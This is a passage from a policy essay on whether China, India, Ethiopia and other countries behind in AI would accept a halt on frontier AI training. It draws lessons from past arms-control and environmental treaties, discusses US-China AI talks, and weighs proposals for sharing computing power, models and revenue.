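Many Japanese officers never accepted this reasoning and regarded the ratio as a humiliation and a threat to the country's defence. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. At a conference in London in 1930, Japan obtained equality in submarines and about 70% of the American tonnage in lighter warships, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted this over the objections of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year.

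By 1934 Japan was demanding full equality, which the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice in December that year that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. The ratio was probably not the only cause. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933, and a government set on expansion might have rejected any limit the other two powers would accept.

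Leaving the treaty did not bring Japan lasting equality. Japan began building the largest battleships in the world, but in 1940 the US Congress approved an enormous expansion of the American navy. Japan's fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one in 1941, and Japanese planners expected that to fall to about 30% by 1944. The treaty had restrained the United States too, though this had become hard to argue in Tokyo.

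#### Battleships and compute

An agreement that froze one country's lead in training compute would resemble the naval ratio, particularly for China, which is close enough to the frontier to resent a permanent second place. If the agreement limited only computing power, countries would probably race to find better methods, as the naval powers raced to build cruisers.

Battleships were easier to limit than frontier AI would be, because they took years to build and foreign observers could see them in the shipyard. Their value also depended mostly on what rivals had, so a navy lost little by giving up ships if its rivals did the same. More capable AI might cure diseases or raise incomes whether or not a rival had it, so countries would give up more by stopping together.

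### What separated acceptance from refusal?

The table compares the three treaties on five conditions that might explain how latecomers responded.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | NPT | Washington Naval Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute for the thing given up | Yes, other chemicals | Allied protection, for some | Cruisers, until 1930 |
| Payment | Most extra costs of switching | Little, apart from civilian technology | None |
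| Security guarantees | Hardly relevant | From allies, outside the treaty | Limits on bases near Japan |
| A believable end to the inequality | Same target for all, with dates | A promise without a date | None |
| Could latecomers have caught up anyway? | China and India could | A few could | Japan probably could not |

Money helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. But the London meeting also produced an offer of technology and an earlier deadline for rich countries, and the trade bans were beginning to take effect, so it is hard to know what money alone would have achieved. Pfluger thinks payments work best alongside a credible threat of sanctions. Most members of the NPT joined with little direct payment. A fund like Montreal's would not have answered India's objection to the NPT, which concerned China and India's own standing in the world.

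The ability to catch up had no consistent effect either. India could build a bomb and stayed out of the NPT, but Sweden joined, even though it had done serious research on nuclear weapons and belonged to no alliance. Japan accepted the naval ratio largely because it could not win an arms race, and later rejected the ratio although it still could not win one. Domestic politics and each government's view of its rivals seem to have mattered as much as its technical prospects.

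Resentment does not always lead a country to leave a treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained about Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, yet only North Korea has withdrawn. Most of them would gain little from leaving and might frighten their neighbours into leaving too. Three famous treaties are too few to establish a general rule, especially since each dealt with a different product and offered several things at once.

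The dates in the Montreal Protocol would be the hardest feature to copy for AI. Negotiators could tell India when its special treatment would end and when rich countries would finish their own phase-outs, because chemists were already developing substitutes. Nobody can say when a halt would end if it lasts until very capable AI is safe to build, so a promise to let latecomers catch up afterwards would have no deadline, like Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

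## Would countries behind in AI accept limits on its development?

A ban on training frontier models could require China to give up a great deal and Ethiopia very little, because countries behind in AI differ greatly in what they could achieve without one. China might match the United States within a few years. India, France, South Korea and the Gulf states have money, engineers or both, but they have much further to go. Ethiopia, like most countries, has almost no prospect of training a frontier model in the time an agreement would last, even if it never joined.

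### What would each latecomer give up?

China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A Chinese leader who accepted a halt would have to explain at home why the country was stopping when it had nearly caught up.

France and the Gulf states would mainly have to give up their ambition to reach the frontier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, names France and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that might eventually join the United States and China there. South Korean companies make much of the memory used with AI chips, so a limit on chip production could also reduce South Korea's export income, even if no Korean developer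 ever reached the frontier.

A simple inequality can represent the choice. A government gains by joining an agreement if:

q × B + r × L > p × V + C

The right-hand side is what a country loses by joining. Its chance of reaching the frontier is p, and being there is worth V, so it gives up p × V. C is its loss from any restrictions on the chips it can buy or the foreign models it can use. On the left, B is the value of what other countries offer in return, and q is the chance that they deliver it. L is what the country would lose in an AI disaster, and r is how much its joining reduces the chance of one.

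Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100 for every country. If China has a 40% chance of reaching the frontier, it gives up 40. India, with a 5% chance, gives up 5, and Ethiopia gives up nothing. An offer of 10 with an even chance of being delivered is worth 5, which just compensates India but covers only an eighth of China's loss. However, if China would lose 2,000 in a disaster, and joining would cut the chance of one by two percentage points, that reduction in risk alone would be worth 40 to China. China's decision may therefore depend more on how dangerous its leaders think AI is than on any payment.

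If Ethiopia joined a ban on frontier training, the risk of disaster would hardly change, but Ethiopia would also have little to lose if the ban covered only training. It could have more to lose if chips or access to models were also restricted.

| What the agreement restricts | China | India, France, South Korea, Gulf states | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Loses a good chance of drawing level | Lose a smaller chance and some planned projects | Loses almost nothing |
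| Chips | Must restrain its own chip industry | Must monitor or scale down new data centres | May pay more for computing power |
| Access to foreign models | Can use its own models | Depend on foreign models to varying degrees | Could lose most of the AI it uses |

Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total, according to *The Differentiated Global South*, a Fudan University report (Cai and Guan, 2026). An agreement that made chips scarcer could make it harder for African universities and hospitals to use AI, even though none of them is close to building superintelligence.

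### China and its dialogue with the United States

China's government has asked for wider access to AI and a larger role in making the rules. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping warned a conference in Shanghai that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil.

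China had already objected to technological monopolies in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, along with coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. American limits on chip exports are the obvious example of such measures.

China has also called for common rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). A ministry spokesman wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

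None of these statements proposes a halt. Keeping AI under human control could require a halt if developers could no longer control their systems, but it could also mean better testing while development continues. China gives up little by supporting global rules as long as the United States opposes them. A limit that slowed only the United States would help China catch up, but stopping both countries would keep China in second place.

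Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, the two governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which describe the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and this commits neither country to limiting development.

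Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the incident channel, both governments would first need a system requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. A halt would probably require them to inspect each other's data centres, which would be a much larger step.

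US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak reports. In November he added pre-release testing of advanced models, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two rivals can usefully discuss all these topics while continuing to build more capable systems.

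Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. At the regional summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow anything to stifle the technology.

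At about the same time, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent also argued that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese systems. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to limit only China's AI development.

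The US and Chinese governments planned another AI session for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that shortly before that meeting, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power. The United States would find it hard to reassure China in this way while proposing a halt that kept American AI ahead.

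### What other latecomers have asked for

France hosted a global AI summit in Paris in February 2025. France, China, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The statement prioritized making AI more accessible and called for avoiding market concentration. It proposed no limit on how capable AI systems could become.

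India hosted the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its themes included wider access to AI resources as well as safe and trusted AI. Dennis and colleagues note that India's national AI programme relies partly on adapting open models. India might therefore object more strongly to a ban on releasing capable models than to a training limit it has not yet reached.

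At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has focused on the digital divide and building countries' capacity to use AI.

Many governments of countries behind in AI have never said whether they would support a halt. A government that asks for cheaper computing power might still want the United States to stop building more powerful systems, or it might oppose any limit because it hopes to benefit from those systems. Its officials may not have formed a view. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries, most in the Global South, that were party to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance.

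Cai and Guan do not expect the Global South to become a united third force alongside the United States and China. They think its governments are more likely to cooperate on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. A country could make progress on all of these without training a frontier model. A halt might therefore still let poorer countries pursue much of what they want, if it left them enough chips and access to existing models.

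### Would a halt lock in inequality?

During a halt, companies would still earn money from existing AI systems, and those systems would still replace workers. Stauffacher, who bases his argument on the development needs of poorer countries, warns that AI may first automate the work that some of them export, such as call-centre work, transcription and junior software jobs. Those countries could lose this work while companies in richer countries kept the income from the models that replaced it.

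Dependence on foreign systems also gives their owners power. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could demand political concessions, as countries that control oil sometimes do. Stauffacher adds a military danger, reporting that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A long halt could leave many countries dependent for years, and the companies that owned the best models would still have the advantage when development resumed.

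One reply is that continuing the race might leave most latecomers even further behind. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Cai and Guan. These figures understate China's effort because much of its funding comes from the state. Training advanced models is also becoming more expensive. Dennis and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and cite a forecast that a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027.

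Whether a halt keeps a gap from closing or from growing depends on who was growing faster. Suppose a leader trains with ten times as much computing power as a latecomer and increases that power fivefold each year. The table shows the gap after three years.

| Latecomer's growth each year | Leader's advantage after three years without a halt | Advantage if both had stopped at the start |
|---|---|---|
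| Threefold | 46 times | 10 times |
| Fivefold | 10 times | 10 times |
| Tenfold | 1.25 times | 10 times |

A latecomer growing tenfold a year would have good reason to complain that a halt had locked in the leader's advantage, but one growing threefold would be relatively better off with the halt. Complaints about lock-in are therefore more persuasive from China, if it really is catching up, than from a country falling further behind.

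But a poor country may care more about what AI can do for it than about its place in the race. Dennis and colleagues report that AI prices have fallen quickly and that the best open models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. If that continued, a clinic in Ethiopia could benefit from more capable models even if Ethiopia built none of them. A halt would delay this benefit. In the meantime, better internet access might help more people than better models, since about a third of the world's population still lacks a reliable connection.

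Another reply is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm latecomers too, including countries that had gained nothing from its development. Lesser disasters might hurt latecomers more than the leaders. Dennis and colleagues point out that if people used AI to make biological weapons, the harm could be greater in poor countries because they have fewer resources to respond.

This gives latecomers a strong reason to want the leaders to stop, if they accept that the danger is real, but it does not determine what they should give up themselves. Ethiopia could benefit from a halt and still have a fair complaint if the agreement made chips more expensive for it to buy and left American companies with most of the income from AI.

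### Sharing computing power, models or money

Benefit sharing is meant to address that complaint. Dennis and colleagues divide the options into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money from the industry. The table lists open models separately from access through a company's own servers because the two raise opposite problems.

| What latecomers receive | Who might pay | Could the provider take it back? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
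|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, data and training methods | Governments, development institutions, charities or AI companies | Cloud access, yes; chips and knowledge, usually not | Potentially the most, because recipients could build new systems |
| Models on the provider's servers | Companies through lower prices, or governments through subsidies | Yes | Less, because the provider can block misuse |
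| Open models | Developers or public funders | No, once people have copied them | Yes, if the models themselves are dangerous |
| Money | Companies, taxpayers or an international fund | Future payments, yes | Little directly, though recipients could spend it on chips |

Latecomers can often trust a form of AI access more when leaders have less control over it. If the United States offered Ethiopia access to a model on American servers, it could cut off that access to stop someone from designing a weapon, but it could also do so during a trade dispute. Ethiopia could keep using an open model it had downloaded whatever the US government did, but so could anyone else with a copy, including someone trying to design a weapon.

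#### Computing power and skills

Governments could share computing power by building a common facility, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN, or by paying for cloud services. Cloud access lets the provider check whether users are training a forbidden model. Dennis and colleagues think chips might eventually have built-in controls, but these need much more research.

Computing power is of little use without people who know how to use it. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A donor might therefore do more by funding research jobs in India than by sending hardware. Under a halt, that funding could include training researchers to adapt existing models or test them for safety, though some of the same skills would help a country build a frontier model later.

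#### Access to existing models

Access is useful only if people can afford it. In early 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, or more than a fifth of average income in countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Dennis and colleagues suggest charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix does. People in rich countries might pretend to live in poorer ones to get the lower price, so companies would need to prevent this.

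Governments could also subsidise access. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. The bank exists to support American exports, so such help also wins customers for American companies. China has similar reasons to offer its models abroad.

#### A share of the proceeds

Money gives recipients the most freedom. Ethiopia could spend it on electricity or schools instead of AI. Governments could tax AI companies and increase foreign aid, or set up a fund that owns shares in the companies and pays out the dividends.

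Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above some very high level. A halt would make this promise less valuable, because developers would be less likely to earn such profits without more capable systems. Some leading developers were still losing money when Dennis and colleagues wrote, so even a large share of their profits could have been nothing.

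A share of revenue would be more dependable. If generative AI earns about $175 billion a year, as estimated, a 10% levy would raise $17.5 billion. Dennis and colleagues estimate that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, so this would be about $25 per person a year. That could matter to a very poor family, but it would not replace the chance to build a major industry.

Potential recipients have good reason to doubt such promises. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, according to figures cited by Dennis and colleagues. A legally binding levy would be more reliable than a voluntary pledge, though Congress could still repeal it.

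#### Conditions and rivalry

Dennis and colleagues suggest making benefits conditional on joining an agreement and following its safety rules. But they warn that an offer could undermine a country's independence if it banned the recipient from developing competing models or required it to use the provider's cloud services. A deal that shared benefits in return for a halt would include such a ban by design. The deal would be easier to accept if the leading countries followed the same rule and recipients could choose among several suppliers.

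Offering benefits could also make a race less likely, because a country that expected to receive a share would lose less by coming second. Sharing the technology itself with a close rival might have the opposite effect. Dennis and colleagues note that some models of competition predict that a narrower gap would encourage the follower to race, because it would have a better chance of winning. Sharing money would create this problem less directly, but it is unlikely to persuade China, which can already fund its own AI industry.

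### ICT4Peace: access with a narrow set of binding rules

Daniel Stauffacher's July 2026 proposal for the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss organisation, would apply binding international rules only to extreme risks from the most advanced systems, such as loss of control or the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and reporting, and decide almost everything else for themselves. Stauffacher acknowledges help with the text from Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

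The binding rules would apply above a training compute threshold set between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and only to systems that had also demonstrated capability well beyond earlier ones. That threshold is 100 to 1,000 times MIRI's ceiling, and the proposal would not in itself require a halt. A latecomer that trained at 10^25 FLOP and increased its compute fivefold each year would lose nothing until it reached the threshold, which would take about 17 months at the lower figure and about 34 at the upper one.

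Stauffacher expects rivals to find such rules easier to negotiate because the same obligations would apply to American, Chinese and European systems. But the effect on countries that are behind would depend on what the rules required above the threshold. Safety audits might delay a Chinese developer by a few months, whereas a ban would stop it from catching up with American companies whose models were already above the threshold.

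In return, latecomers would receive help to adapt open models to their own languages and needs, and to build regional computing facilities. Stauffacher cites the Swiss model Apertus as an example of what public institutions can provide. Its developers published its weights (the internal numbers that make it work), training data and method, so other countries can use, study and change it.

He looks mainly to development banks, multilateral funds and aid agencies for the money. They have experience funding the electricity and internet connections that AI needs, but relying on them could let the leading AI companies pay too little. Germany and Japan would contribute as major donors even though they do not lead in AI. If total aid stayed the same, money for computing might also come out of budgets for health or education. Poor countries already in debt would need grants, because even a cheap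 loan for a data centre has to be repaid.

Stauffacher wants access to be "real, funded, and early" because many developing countries believe the promise to share peaceful nuclear technology was never properly kept. Early delivery would help latecomers trust the agreement, since they would receive something before the rules constrained them. The leading countries would then risk a latecomer accepting years of assistance and refusing to comply when it reached the threshold. Paying in annual stages and making part of the support depend on inspections would divide that risk more evenly.

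Sharing small open models would probably add little danger, particularly where similar ones were already available. More capable models would need testing before release, because users can remove safeguards. A regional computing facility would need monitoring, because if it was large enough to serve several countries, its members might eventually be able to use it for a forbidden training run.

### Fudan: different help for different countries

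Cai and Guan sort the Global South by what countries can do and what they want from AI governance. They measure capability by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and government institutions. The result is four types, which would need different things from an agreement:

- Most African Union members put development first.
- The countries of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, try to balance outside rules with their own priorities.
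- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want greater control over technology and regulation.
- Pacific and Caribbean island states depend heavily on rules and support from international organisations.

A Pacific island state might value free access to a foreign model, while India might see the same offer as an attempt to keep it dependent. Cai and Guan therefore usefully correct proposals that treat the Global South as one negotiating partner, though countries within each type can also disagree. Saudi Arabia, for instance, has far more money per head to spend on AI than India.

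They recommend an international source of finance to help countries evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and obtain computing power. Whoever agreed to contribute would pay. They also want governance rules phased in for countries with little capacity, which would give those countries extra time. Giving Fiji extra time to set up a regulator would create little danger for anyone else, unlike letting a country continue frontier development.

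Cai and Guan also propose contract terms that prevent lock-in. A government using a foreign system might, for example, have the right to move its data to another supplier. This right would reduce a supplier's power to raise prices or make political demands. It would not ensure that donors paid what they had promised, and it would be of limited use if only two countries supplied the best models.

Skills in evaluating models and regulating purchases would spread little dangerous capability. Computing power would need the same monitoring as under the other proposals.

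China could gain influence from this kind of assistance. The report, which comes from Fudan, a Chinese university, credits China's open models and digital infrastructure with offering developing countries an alternative. An alternative does give them more choice, but an African government could become dependent on Chinese suppliers just as it could on American ones, so terms against lock-in would have to apply to both.

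### Who would receive the best offers?

Self-interest would give the United States the most reason to pay countries that could otherwise build dangerous systems or help others do so. The United Arab Emirates has money and plans for large data centres, so its cooperation would matter much more than Ethiopia's, even though Ethiopians need help far more. A deal based on security might therefore offer more to the richer country.

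Mozambique can bargain with its undeveloped gas, but few of the poorest countries have anything comparable in AI. Ethiopia, for example, would have to justify support for its schools and internet connections by its wider claim to development, which it would have whether or not work on frontier AI stopped.

China would need different terms. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with rivals to reassure them about their economic and security interests, though they expect this to be politically difficult. The United States could, for example, let China buy more chips for running existing models, but inspectors would have to make sure China did not use them for forbidden training. China might also want an equal say in when development resumed, since without one it could be agreeing to remain second for as long as the United States chose.
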